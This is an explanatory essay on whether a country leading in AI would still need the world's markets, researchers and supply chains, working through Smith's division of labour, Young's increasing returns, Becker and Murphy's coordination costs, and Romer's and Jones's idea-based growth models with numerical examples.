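# Market size, increasing returns and whether an AI leader needs the world's scale

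## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Economists since Adam Smith have argued that people in larger markets are more productive and that larger populations make more discoveries. If they are right, every country gains from the customers, suppliers and researchers in all the others, and a small country loses more than a large one when it is cut off from them. But if AI systems do the work and the research, does the country that runs the most of them still need the rest of the world?

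An AI leader is the country or bloc with the most capable AI systems and the ability to run many copies of them. Whether it needs the world's scale matters most in an automated economy, where AI systems and robots can do nearly all mental and physical work. No such economy exists, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computing power alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, once AI systems match human experts at AI research and cost no more to run than today's systems. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

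*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence. In the first, industrializing countries pulled away from everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers the most extreme version of the question.

### Three things called scale

"Scale" can mean the number of buyers over whom a producer spreads a cost, the number of minds that produce ideas, or the quantity of physical inputs such as chips, electricity, factories and ores. People switch between these meanings without noticing, although a country may have plenty of one kind of scale and little of another.

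The United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The dataset behind that figure covers only 10 to 20 percent of the global total, so the true share could differ a good deal. Yet the United States accounted for only 19 percent of traffic to ChatGPT, its best-known AI product, with the rest coming from abroad. The supply chain for chips also crosses many borders, and Washington has set up a partnership called Pax Silica to secure it. Its members range from Japan, which makes semiconductor equipment, to Qatar, which invests in data centres.

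An AI leader adds minds directly when it runs more AI researchers. Much of the disagreement is about whether those minds can also make up for missing buyers or factories.

### Fixed costs and returns to scale

Production has constant returns to scale when doubling every input exactly doubles output, and increasing returns to scale when it more than doubles output. Jones (2007) explains the difference with the example of an antibiotic in *Growth and Ideas*, a textbook chapter. A factory makes 100 doses a day at $10 a dose. A second factory, with identical workers and materials, makes another 100 at the same cost, so returns are constant so far.

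But somebody first had to find the formula, which costs $800 million in the example. This is a fixed cost, which the company pays once however many doses it sells. The first $800 million therefore produces no doses, and the next $800 million produces 80 million. Doubling the total budget again, from $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion, triples output to 240 million doses.

By the same arithmetic, the advantage of a larger market shrinks as the market grows. With 80 million doses sold, each dose costs $20, half of it for the formula. With 800 million it costs $11, and with 8 billion it costs $10.10. The first tenfold growth of the market cuts the cost by 45 percent and the second by only 8 percent. A country whose home market already covers the fixed cost comfortably therefore gains little in unit cost by selling the same product abroad. But a country that wants products with far larger fixed costs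 may need foreign buyers too, because no company will pay for the search unless it expects enough sales to recover the money.

### Rival and nonrival goods

The formula also differs from the doses in being a nonrival good, which means that any number of factories can use it at once. A dose is a rival good because it serves only one use at a time. Jones's other example is a computer factory in Taiwan where 27 assembly lines build laptops from a single design. A 28th line would need its own machines and workers but could use the same design.

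Increasing returns follow from this. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel prize, sets out the reasoning. To double output, it is enough to replicate all the rival inputs and use the same ideas in the new plant. If the ideas improve as well, output more than doubles. A standard formula makes this concrete:

Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas. Doubling K and L doubles Y, and doubling A as well quadruples Y. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) built a theory of growth on nonrival ideas and concluded that joining world markets raises growth.

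A nonrival good isn't necessarily available to everyone. Patents and secrecy can keep others from using an idea, and a society can lose one, as happened with Roman concrete. A country therefore depends on its research pool, meaning all the researchers whose discoveries its economy can use. The pool may extend far beyond the country's border, and it may shrink if other countries start keeping their discoveries to themselves.

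AI systems have both nonrival and rival parts. The file that holds a trained model is nonrival, and its owner can copy it to every data centre in the country at almost no cost. But each running copy occupies chips that cannot be used for anything else at the same time. An AI leader can therefore add AI researchers without raising or educating anyone, but only as many as its chips and electricity can support.

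### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. It grows hyperbolically when its growth rate rises with its size, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) retells a toy model of hyperbolic growth that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and then run on those faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year.

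| Size (start = 1) | Exponential: time for this doubling | Exponential: total time | Hyperbolic: time for this doubling | Hyperbolic: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 2 years | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 8 | 2 years | 6 years | 6 months | 3 years 6 months |
| 16 | 2 years | 8 years | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 32 | 2 years | 10 years | 6 weeks | about 3 years 10 months |

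Taken literally, the hyperbolic path reaches infinity at the end of the fourth year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this; some limit would stop the process first, and the curve is useful only before that point. Ord also warns against reading too much into a rising growth rate. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent is faster than exponential, but a quantity whose growth rate kept rising by 10 points a month would not reach infinity at any date.

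Under exponential growth at equal rates, a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's keeps that twofold lead. If two economies instead follow the hyperbolic path in the table, and each one's growth depends only on its own output, a leader that starts twice as large is three times as large after a year and five times as large after eighteen months. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each economy grows only from its own output, because trade and shared discoveries let smaller economies grow as parts of a larger one.

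### How research effort becomes technology

Economists describe the growth of technology with an idea production function, which relates new discoveries to the research that goes into them. The most common form goes back to work that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time.
- E is research effort, the effective amount of research work that people or AI systems do.
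- δ (delta) is a constant that sets how much discovery a given effort yields.
- λ (lambda) is the returns to parallel effort: how much faster discovery goes when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the discovery. Below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.
- β (beta) is rising difficulty: how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances. At β = 0 it does not get harder.

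Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · E^λ / A^β. Effort raises this rate and past progress lowers it. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004), a handbook chapter with the same title as the textbook chapter, describes two ways past progress can affect a researcher. Earlier discoveries may help, as shoulders to stand on, or the best ideas may already be taken, like fish from a pond. When β is between 0 and 1, the first effect is stronger, so each researcher adds more to A than before, but not enough to keep its percentage growth steady. When β is above 1, the second effect is stronger, and each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

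The evidence that β is above zero is strong. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that the doubling of chip density known as Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They find the same pattern across industries, products and firms. In their simplest equation, economic growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. Growth has held up only because the number of researchers rose while their productivity fell.

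For technology as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4. With that λ, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by 68 percent. With both values, once technology has doubled, it takes about nine times the original research effort to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. A leader that has half the research pool at home and loses access to the other half would keep about 59 percent of its pace of discovery, because some of the foreign research duplicated work at home. If λ were 1, it would keep 50 percent.

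The ratio of the two parameters, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort. It matters most when AI does all the research. Suppose that the stock of chips is fixed and that A measures how efficiently AI software uses them. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the added difficulty divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, progress speeds up with every doubling. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and below 1 it gradually slows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the slowing case "fizzling out". (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, though the threshold is again 1.)

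For AI software, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which puts r at about 1.4. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the next two would take 3.4 and 2.6, and within about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is now. But the estimates are imprecise. In two of the three subfields the plausible range for r reaches well below 1, and a λ above 1 is hard to reconcile with researchers getting in one another's way. The high λ may partly reflect growth in computing power over the same years. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback from AI to AI research is strengthening but is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

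The figures for technology as a whole give a much lower r, about 0.3. At that value, each advance generates less extra research effort than the next one needs, so growth lasts only as long as effort keeps rising from some other source. A leader could therefore have accelerating progress in AI software and still need more and more research to keep improving batteries, drugs or chipmaking.

### What would make the world's scale decisive

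Trade and foreign discoveries would almost certainly make an AI leader richer. But they are decisive only if inputs from the rest of the world determine whether the leader pulls away or a rival overtakes it.

The money value of the leader's foreign trade is a poor guide to whether the leader needs that trade to pull away from its rivals. Suppose that trade raises the leader's output by a fifth, but the leader would pull away without it. The country would lose a lot of output by giving up the trade, but the trade would not be decisive. Now suppose that the leader cannot expand its data centres without a machine that only foreigners make, and that a rival who can still buy the machine overtakes it in the meantime. The machine is decisive, even if it makes up a tiny share of the leader's imports.

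This idea is narrower than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", an advantage large enough for complete world domination, because an economy can pull away from its rivals without dominating them. Forethought takes Bostrom's concept as its starting point.

One answer is that an AI leader could get the scale it needs by running more AI researchers, and could extend its lead without the rest of the world. The other is that the world's chips, factories, customers and discoveries would still outweigh what any one country could produce at home, so a leader without them would fall behind a rival that had them.

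## Why a larger market allows finer specialization: Smith and Young

The oldest argument that a country needs the world's scale is that it needs the world's buyers. Adam Smith held that people produce more when they specialize, and that they can specialize only as far as others will buy what they make. If that still holds in an automated economy, an AI leader that lost its foreign markets would have to use less specialized and less productive methods, however many AI researchers it ran.

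### The pin factory

Smith opens *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with pin-making, which he describes as a trade of about eighteen operations, from drawing the wire to putting the finished pins into paper (chapter 1, *Of the Division of Labor*, Econlib's online edition). He had seen a small, badly equipped workshop where ten men shared these operations and made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He reckoned that an untrained man working alone could not have made 20 a day, and perhaps not even one. On those figures, dividing the work raised output per man by a factor of at least 240.

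Smith gives three reasons why dividing labor raises output. First, practice makes a worker faster. A blacksmith who has never made nails manages 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, one who sometimes makes them 800 to 1,000, and boys who have never had another trade more than 2,300. Second, a specialist loses no time moving between jobs, unlike the country weaver who has to walk from his loom to his field and who, in Smith's opinion, dawdles before starting work at either. Third, a worker who thinks about one operation all day is likely to invent a machine for it. Smith's example is a boy who opened and closed a valve on an early steam engine. He wanted to play, so he tied a string from the valve to a moving part, and the engine then worked the valve by itself.

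In the second chapter, Smith argues that people start out much alike and that their trades make them different, according to AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations*. The gain from practice therefore comes almost entirely from what people learn rather than from inborn talent.

Smith's pin-making figures exaggerate the gain from dividing labor. Peaucelle and Guthrie (2011), in *How Adam Smith Found Inspiration in French Texts on Pin Making*, went back to the eighteenth-century descriptions behind his account and found eight or nine separate trades rather than eighteen. To become a master in the old guilds, a pin-maker had to make 1,000 pins from start to finish, which they suppose took half a day. At that rate, a trained man working alone would have made about 2,000 pins a day, and dividing the work would have multiplied output by 2.4. That figure is rough, because the half-day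 is a guess and a candidate under examination works slowly. But it compares specialists with a trained generalist, whereas Smith compared them with a beginner. The trained generalist is the right comparison for an automated economy, because an AI model that has learned every operation is like a trained worker in each of them.

### The Highland nailer

Specialists have to exchange what they make for everything else they need, so they need enough buyers. Smith illustrates this in his third chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, with a nailer who makes 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a year of 300 working days. In the remote Highlands of Scotland, he could not have sold even one day's output in a year. Nobody there could make a living from nails alone, so the country smith did every kind of ironwork. Farmers likewise baked and brewed for themselves.

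The extent of the market also depends on the cost of transport. Smith calculated that six or eight men with a ship could move as much between London and Edinburgh as 100 men with 50 wagons and 400 horses. He thought this was why industry had first developed on coasts and navigable rivers. Price also affects the extent of the market. In Econlib's *I'll Stick With These*, a village pin-maker who cannot sell all the pins he could make goes back to the old methods, while a more ambitious one looks for another answer, such as cutting the price and selling to the next village.

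The French pin trade shows how market size limits specialization within an industry. The man who cut the pins to length could cut 36,000 an hour, too many for even a large workshop to keep him busy, so he worked for several. He could specialize because his market was larger than any one employer. The trade also shows that the gains from specialization can run out. Some workshops split the slowest operation, fixing the heads, between a child and an adult, and saved nothing. In 1794 the Norman village of Bourth had 500 pin-makers in 70 workshops, and Peaucelle and Guthrie conclude that the larger workshops were no more productive than the smaller ones.

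Output per worker in pin-making rose about tenfold in the early nineteenth century, after the American inventor John Howe introduced a pin-making machine, according to Reason's *Adam Smith Needs a Paper Clip*. Critics of Smith also doubted the other two gains, greater dexterity and less time lost switching tasks. The Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart considered both small, as the encyclopedia article *Division of Labor* recounts. The economist Stephen Marglin, whose critique Tinel (2013) examines in *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour?*, pointed out that workers can save most of the switching time by staying with one task for a few days rather than for life. He also inferred from pin workers' pay that their skills were ordinary.

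### How markets and specialization enlarge each other

The American economist Allyn Young argued in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928) that splitting a complicated process into simple steps matters mainly because machines can do simple steps. But a machine is worth making only if there is enough work for it. Nobody would make a hammer to drive one nail, and Henry Ford's methods would have been absurdly expensive for a hundred cars. Young called production with specialized equipment "roundabout" because people first make the tools and then use them to make the goods. The same limit applies to the machine makers, since the number of cars sold determines how many special machines car makers will order, and so how far the machine makers can specialize.

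A larger market therefore creates new kinds of firms. Young's example is printing, where the successors of the early printers include separate makers of wood pulp, paper, ink, type metal and printing tools. Each supplier spreads its equipment over the needs of the whole trade, which no single printer could do.

Young then argued that a market's size depends on its buying power, not on area or population alone. Buying power comes from production, because in the economy as a whole producers pay for one another's goods with their own, so the total market is the total volume of production. Smith's theorem then implies a feedback loop in which specialization raises output, higher output enlarges the market, and the larger market permits more specialization. Suppose that a better furnace makes steel cheaper. Toolmakers can then sell more tools, which justifies special machines in their workshops.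 Builders and farmers get cheaper tools, produce more, and have more to spend on everything, including steel. Young thought that this process could continue with a constant population and without new scientific discoveries.

This process slows when people buy hardly any more of a good as its price falls, or when materials are scarce. Industries also have to grow in proportion to one another, because extra steel creates no demand for tools if nobody can use the steel. Young wrote that even an industrial dictator with foresight and knowledge could not pack half a century of ordinary progress into a few years. People would have to learn new trades and move to new places, and capital would take time to accumulate. An automated economy would largely avoid the delay of retraining and moving people, because its owners could install new skills in robots and ship them where they wanted, but it would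 still have to build the capital.

Young's evidence is thin because it rests on one comparison between countries that differed in many other ways. He pointed to the higher productivity of American industry, which could sell across a continent without tariffs, and thought the size of that market was the most important single factor behind it, taking the country's natural resources as given.

A large world market also benefits some countries more than others. Ho (2026), in *Two types of division of labour in Adam Smith's Wealth of Nations*, stresses that some industries offer far more room than others for dividing work and adding machines, so technological gaps between countries can widen. Smith had noticed this difference between industries. Poland, though much poorer than France, sold corn of the same quality just as cheaply but had hardly any manufactures. An AI leader that sold machinery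 to the world and bought ores in return could gain more than its trading partners.

### Coordination and knowledge as rival limits

Becker and Murphy, in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first appeared in 1992), agree that specialization raises productivity but deny that market size usually limits it. Pins were cheap to ship, so if market size were the limit, they ask, why did the several pin factories in Smith's England not combine and divide the work further? A modern city likewise has many paediatricians with much the same skills. Each could specialize in one childhood disease, but parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to go from one specialist to the next.

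In Becker and Murphy's model, a team is everyone who contributes to a product, in one firm or in many. A larger team produces more per member, because each member practises fewer tasks. But it also costs more to coordinate, since people misunderstand one another, shirk, or hold out for a bigger share. The best size is the one at which a further specialist would add as much to the costs as to the output. With invented numbers, the balance for a team of n people might look like this:

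net output per member = 20√n − n

Someone working alone produces 19. Each member of a team of 100 produces 100, which is the maximum, and in a team of 400 the losses cancel all the gains. A market of 1,000 people would have room for ten teams of 100, and a larger market would not raise output per person.

If coordination costs fall to a quarter of their previous level, the last term becomes n/4 and the best team has 1,600 members. The market of 1,000 is too small for that team, so market size again limits specialization, as Smith argued. More knowledge has the same effect in the model, because it raises what each specialist can achieve. So if AI systems reduce coordination costs and increase knowledge, market size could matter more than it does today, provided that specialization still raises output.

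Becker and Murphy note that probably no more than 15 percent of physicians specialized in the nineteenth century, while over 75 percent of American physicians have in recent years. They attribute the increase to the growth of medical knowledge, but larger cities and better transport would have had the same effect, and they concede that such examples often fit either explanation. Their argument gets weaker as fewer specialists offer the same skill, and is weakest where the whole world has only one or two suppliers.

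Brander (1979), in *The Division of Labour and Increasing Returns to Scale*, found a gap in Smith's theorem, which depends on how scale affects economies of scope (the savings from carrying out several activities together) rather than on increasing returns. The Highland smith uses one forge for nails, horseshoes and ploughs. While orders are few, three specialists with three half-idle forges would cost more. Once there are enough orders to keep three forges busy, sharing a forge saves nothing and the specialists can produce more cheaply. But if doing everything together stayed cheaper at any volume, production could grow very large and unit costs could fall very low without anybody specializing.

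Unlike furnaces, presses and assembly lines, a general AI model has economies of scope that persist as the market grows, because the same training serves every trade.

### Which gains survive automation

AI would weaken the gain from practice most. Smith's nail-makers differ in skill because each has to learn separately, in a single lifetime. An AI model is a nonrival good, so a developer can train it once and copy it. A robot in the Highlands could run that model, make the village's nails at an expert's speed in a morning and bake bread in the afternoon. The village could then have a nailer's skill without buying 300,000 nails a year. In Becker and Murphy's model, the efficient team has one member if a larger team brings no benefit.

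Some specialized software would remain. A model trained for one job can be smaller and cheaper to run than a general one, so training it may be worthwhile if enough people need that job done. *Capitalism and the Factory System* (Leijonhufvud, 1986) quotes a similar argument about wages that the mathematician Charles Babbage made in 1832. Babbage argued that a manufacturer who divides the work can buy exactly the skill and strength each step needs. A worker who did every step would have to be skilled enough for the hardest and strong enough for the heaviest. An automated factory could likewise reserve its large models and expensive robots for the difficult steps.

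Saving time between jobs would also matter less. Software does not slow down when it switches tasks, though a person or machine still has to change the mould in a press. If that takes two hours, the press is idle 20 percent of the time with eight-hour runs and 2.4 percent with eighty-hour runs. Longer runs need more sales or more storage. But by Marglin's argument, runs of a few days are long enough, and most countries could provide the sales or storage for those.

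Smith's third gain from the division of labour, the use of machinery, involves both inventing machines and using them. In his example, a boy thought about how to improve a steam engine's valve because operating it was his job. Whoever runs AI researchers can assign them to any such problem, even if the market has not created a job that involves it, so invention would depend much less on how finely workers divide their labour. Using a machine would still require enough work to keep it busy.

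Leijonhufvud uses an example to separate better use of equipment from greater skill. Five craftsmen make a product in five steps, each of which needs a different tool. If each craftsman makes the whole product, each needs all five tools but uses only one at a time, so 20 of the 25 tools are idle at any moment. If each does one step and passes the work on, five tools are enough. This saving does not require anyone to become more skilful, so five robots that could each do every step would save just as many tools by dividing the work.

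A larger market can then fill the remaining idle time. Suppose the fourth robot in the line is busy only half the day. The factory cannot buy half a robot, but if it sells twice as much, it can run two lines that share the fourth robot and double its output with nine robots instead of ten. Leijonhufvud adds that these savings shrink as output grows, because less idle time is left to fill. Machines that are worth using only at a larger output can bring further savings.

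### A machine at small and large outputs

Suppose that a general-purpose robot can make a metal part for $5. A press built for that part costs $10 million and then makes each one for $1. A plant devoted entirely to the part costs $1 billion and makes each one for $0.50. The cost per part depends on how many the producer sells while the equipment lasts:

| Parts sold | Robot | Press | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
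| 100,000 | $5.00 | $101.00 | $10,000.50 |
| 10 million | $5.00 | $2.00 | $100.50 |
| 10 billion | $5.00 | $1.00 | $0.60 |

The press is cheaper than the robot above 2.5 million parts, and the plant becomes cheaper than the press just below 2 billion. A country that needs a billion parts would choose the press and pay $1.01 for each. In a market of 10 billion, it would pay $0.60, or 41 percent less. For the antibiotic whose formula cost $800 million, the advantage of a larger market kept shrinking because the method of production never changed. Here the advantage grows again when the market is large enough to justify the next method. Heal (1998), in *The Economics of Increasing Returns*, interprets Smith as holding that machinery has a minimum efficient scale and that small, isolated markets cannot justify the investment.

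Automation would not necessarily lower that scale. If AI systems cut every cost by nine tenths, the press would cost $1 million and save 40 cents a part, so its owner would still have to sell 2.5 million parts to recover its cost. The necessary market shrinks only if the cost of building the press falls by a larger proportion than the saving on each part. That could happen if most of the cost of the press were design, and AI systems did that work almost for free.

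Better robots would help a small economy in another way. If a general-purpose robot could make the part for $1.50, the press would be competitive only at sales of 20 million parts or more, so fewer producers would specialize. But a country without a large market would lose less, because it would pay at most $1.50 where it used to pay up to $5. This is the best reason to think that a fairly small automated economy could manage on its own. How far it holds depends on the product, and for advanced chips, an extreme case of specialization, no general-purpose machine comes close to matching the specialized ones.

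Market size also affects competition. In a market of 2 billion parts, one plant can cover its costs but two cannot, so buyers get a low-cost process but only one supplier. Heal regards this as a conflict within Smith's work between efficiency from scale and efficiency from competition, and quotes John Stuart Mill on the same problem among London's gas and water companies. A market of 10 billion parts could support three plants at $0.80 a part. A leader that relied only on its home market might have to choose more often between low costs and competing suppliers.

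### An economy as its own customer

If a market consists of production, as Young argued, a large market does not need many people. By his measure, an economy that produces $10 trillion a year with a million people and a great many robots is as large a market as one that produces the same amount with a billion people. Most buyers in the robot economy are firms. Mines buy robots, robot factories buy motors, and motor factories buy copper from the mines. Even if households buy no motors, a hundred million robots with 30 motors each need 3 billion motors, enough to justify a specialized plant on the figures above.

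The faster such an economy grows, the larger the share of its output it can sell to its own firms. Suppose that its equipment is worth twice its annual output and that a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. To grow by 3 percent a year, the economy has to spend 26 percent of its output on new equipment. To grow by 30 percent, it has to spend 80 percent, so households and government need to buy only the remaining fifth.

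According to AdamSmithWorks' reading of Smith, wealth is the ability to consume, and production is only a means to it. Factories that build more factories make nobody better off until somebody gets something they want. Slower growth would also leave more output to be consumed. At 3 percent growth, households and government would have to consume 74 percent of the output. If government consumed none of it, each of the million inhabitants would have to consume $7.4 million worth of goods and services a year.

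They could afford it if they owned the robots, since all income from production goes to somebody. If a few thousand of them owned everything, the rest might be unable to buy much of what they wanted. It is harder to say whether they would want it, and in what form. A million rich people will not buy a billion phones. They may want larger houses and goods made to their own taste, which offer less room for long runs on specialized machines. Young's warning about goods that people will not buy in larger quantities applies here.

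A government can be a very large customer even if it has few citizens. It can order weapons, power stations, laboratories and data centres almost without limit, and an AI leader racing a rival would have reasons to do so. Private investors are more likely to hold back, because they build factories to sell the products at a profit, and a chain of factories that supply one another has to end in sales to a final buyer. If investors foresee too few of those sales, they may stop building while faster growth is still technically possible. The demand objection is therefore stronger against an economy that depends on private investment than against one whose government wants productive capacity for its own sake.

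Any likely leader would have many millions of consumers. Its difficulty would come before it has built the robots, while it still has an ordinary national economy, because by Young's definition its home market can be no larger than what it already produces. Sales abroad, including those of its AI companies, can help pay for specialized equipment in those years. Industries would also have to keep pace with one another. If the leader's software became ten times as productive while its mines and power stations grew by only a tenth, its market for machinery would grow by much less than tenfold, because the slower industries could neither supply the materials for many more machines nor buy many more themselves.

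## Ideas that everyone can use at once: Romer's model and Jones's correction

A press can fill only so many orders, but every factory in the world can use its design at once. An AI leader that lost contact with other countries could therefore lose designs as well as buyers. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, a country with fewer researchers to draw on grows more slowly for ever. Charles Jones found in 1995 that the history of rich countries contradicts this prediction, and he changed one equation. In Jones's version, the country ends up with less technology than it would have had, but it eventually grows as fast as before.

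### Why inventors need a monopoly

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, growth comes from better instructions for combining raw materials. Around 1890, people could make images with iron oxide only by using it as a pigment. By 1990, manufacturers were putting it on plastic tape for videocassettes. The underlying physics came from universities, but private firms developed the video recorder because they hoped to profit from it.

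A firm cannot earn that profit under ordinary competition, which pushes the price of a product down to the cost of making one more. Suppose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a disk drive, and the firm then needs a $10 million factory and 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. At the competitive price, sales cover the wages and the interest on the factory, with nothing left to pay the engineers. The firm will pay for the design only if, for a while, it can keep others from making the same drive and charge more than the drive costs to produce.

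Economists call a good excludable when its owner can stop others from using it. Romer treats a design as nonrival and partly excludable. A patent on a widget stops other firms from making widgets, but another inventor can still read the patent application and use the knowledge in it to design a "wodget". The first inventor earns money from the product but gets nothing for helping other researchers.

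A country that fell out with its neighbours could lose one of these benefits and keep the other. It might no longer get foreign machines but still be able to read foreign patents, or it might lose touch with foreign laboratories but go on importing machines.

### Romer's model step by step

Researchers in the model design new kinds of machines. A manufacturer buys the patent on a design, builds the machine and rents it to the firms that make final goods. Those firms use every kind of machine invented, and the level of technology, A, is the number of kinds. More kinds mean more output because each extra machine of the same kind adds less than the one before, so a firm gains more from its first computer than from its hundredth truck.

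Suppose that skilled workers, other workers and machines each account for a third of production. The patent holder then earns most by renting out the machine for three times what it costs to supply, so two thirds of the rent is profit. Manufacturers bid for the patent until its price equals the present value of the future profit, and that money goes to the researchers. Romer assumes that patents last forever, which keeps the mathematics simple. The reward from a real patent is smaller because the monopoly ends when the patent expires.

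New designs appear at the rate

dA/dt = δ · H · A

H is the human capital in research, which depends on how many people do research and on their education and experience. The equation is the idea production function with λ = 1, β = 0 and human capital as the research effort. Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, δ · H. Doubling the human capital in research therefore doubles the growth rate for as long as those people stay in research.

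The A on the right-hand side stands for the help researchers get from earlier discoveries. An engineer today achieves more than an equally educated engineer a hundred years ago because today's engineer can build on a century of solved problems. In the equation, this help grows exactly in proportion to A. Romer acknowledged that endless growth was therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made the assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence that research opportunities were running out.

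### Why a billion customers are not enough

The total number of workers has no effect on growth in this model. More workers need more machines, so patents become more valuable and research pays better. But skilled people also become more valuable in manufacturing, by the same proportion, so none move into research. Romer notes that the two effects cancel exactly only because of the equations he chose. With other equations, a larger labour force could speed up growth or slow it down. More human capital does speed up growth, because research uses human capital more intensively than any other activity.

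Romer concluded that growth depends on integration with economies that have a great deal of human capital. He also concluded that population is the wrong measure of market size, and that a large domestic market such as China's or India's does not replace trade with the rest of the world. If a closed economy has too little human capital, nobody finds research worthwhile and growth stops.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose again that the three inputs count equally, that people discount the future by 2 percent a year, and that they value every 1 percent rise in consumption equally. Suppose also that technology would grow by 8 percent a year if all skilled people did research. Romer's formula then gives growth of 2 percent a year, with a quarter of skilled people doing research. If two such countries had always been one economy, that economy would grow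 by 5.2 percent a year. Growth more than doubles because there are twice as many skilled people and the share doing research rises to nearly a third.

### If AI systems supply the research effort

Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add. Teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first, nobody can add in two places at once, and the skill is lost when its owner dies. Human capital therefore has an upper limit in any population of fixed size.

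An AI system's ability to add is much closer to a design, since only the chips that run each copy are rival. If AI research effort replaced H, the right measure of a country's size would be how much research its chips and models could do. Romer's remark about population would then apply even more strongly. A small population would not handicap a leader's research, and joining with a billion people who had hardly any chips would add little to the leader's research capacity.

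The Council of Economic Advisers puts the American share of AI computing capacity at 74 percent, which gives a rough idea of what a leader would gain from other countries' research, although the underlying data are incomplete. If research effort were proportional to computing capacity, access to everyone else's discoveries would expand the American research pool by 35 percent and the pool of all the other countries together almost fourfold. In Romer's model, an open world would therefore speed up the leader's growth but speed up everyone else's much more. The calculation leaves out human researchers, who are far less concentrated in one country, and assumes that every country uses the same share of its chips for research.

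Romer's advice on investment would change as well. In his model, a subsidy for machines does not speed up growth, because research uses no machines. But a government that pays for data centres that run AI researchers is paying for research directly.

### Opening the border between two identical countries

Whether a country needs foreign goods or foreign knowledge depends on what its researchers work with. In *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990) imagined two identical countries completely cut off from each other, and worked out what would happen if they could exchange goods alone, or both goods and ideas. Because the countries are identical, neither has a comparative advantage, and any lasting gain comes from scale alone.

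In one version, research uses only skilled people and existing knowledge, as in Romer's equation. The countries start to trade machines, so factories in each can use the other's, but nobody can learn how a foreign machine works by taking it apart. If the two countries had invented entirely different machines and the three inputs count equally, output jumps by 59 percent. It reaches twice its former path once both countries have built enough machines of every kind.

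Yet the growth rate ends up where it was. A patent now earns money in two markets, so research pays twice as well. But skilled people also earn twice as much in manufacturing, because they have twice as many kinds of machines to work with. So nobody changes jobs, and each researcher still builds on only one country's discoveries.

Growth rises when ideas cross the border as well. Researchers can then use both countries' discoveries, which doubles their productivity and attracts more skilled people into research. The two countries grow as fast as they would if they had merged, even though nobody has migrated.

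In the other version, research uses skilled people, other workers and machines in the same proportions as manufacturing does. Knowledge of earlier designs doesn't help, so ideas that cross the border add nothing. Trade in machines is enough to raise growth. A new design always costs the same quantity of goods to develop, but the profit from it doubles when the market does. Investors rush to fund designs and bid up the interest rate until the profit only just covers the cost again. People save more at the higher rate, and the economy grows faster.

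With the same invented numbers as before, both versions start with growth of 2 percent and an interest rate of 4 percent:

| What crosses the border | Growth if research uses people and knowledge | Growth if research uses equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| Goods | 2% | 4.3% |
| Goods and ideas | 5.2% | 4.3% |

If ideas cross the border but goods do not, the gain depends on how much the two countries' discoveries overlap. Without trade, researchers have no reason to avoid inventing the same things, and they can copy foreign designs for their home market. Communication gains the countries nothing if they already know the same things, but it can gain them a lot if their knowledge differs. When medieval travellers opened overland routes to China, transport was too expensive for trade in goods to matter much, but the travellers brought back the principle of the compass and the formula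 for gunpowder.

In both versions, Rivera-Batiz and Romer trace the gain to the fixed cost of a design. Two isolated countries may each pay for the same invention, but an integrated world needs to pay for it only once. They expected their results to apply mainly to similar, developed regions such as North America, Europe and Japan. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman had shown that when countries differ, trade can draw skilled people out of research and slow growth worldwide. This caveat applies to an AI leader, which would differ a great deal from most of its trading partners.

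### Research that runs on chips

Research by AI systems resembles the version with equipment, because the AI researchers and many of their experiments need chips and electricity. The leader's research might suffer badly if it could no longer buy foreign chipmaking machines, even if it could read every foreign paper, and might suffer less if foreign laboratories stopped publishing but it could still buy the machines.

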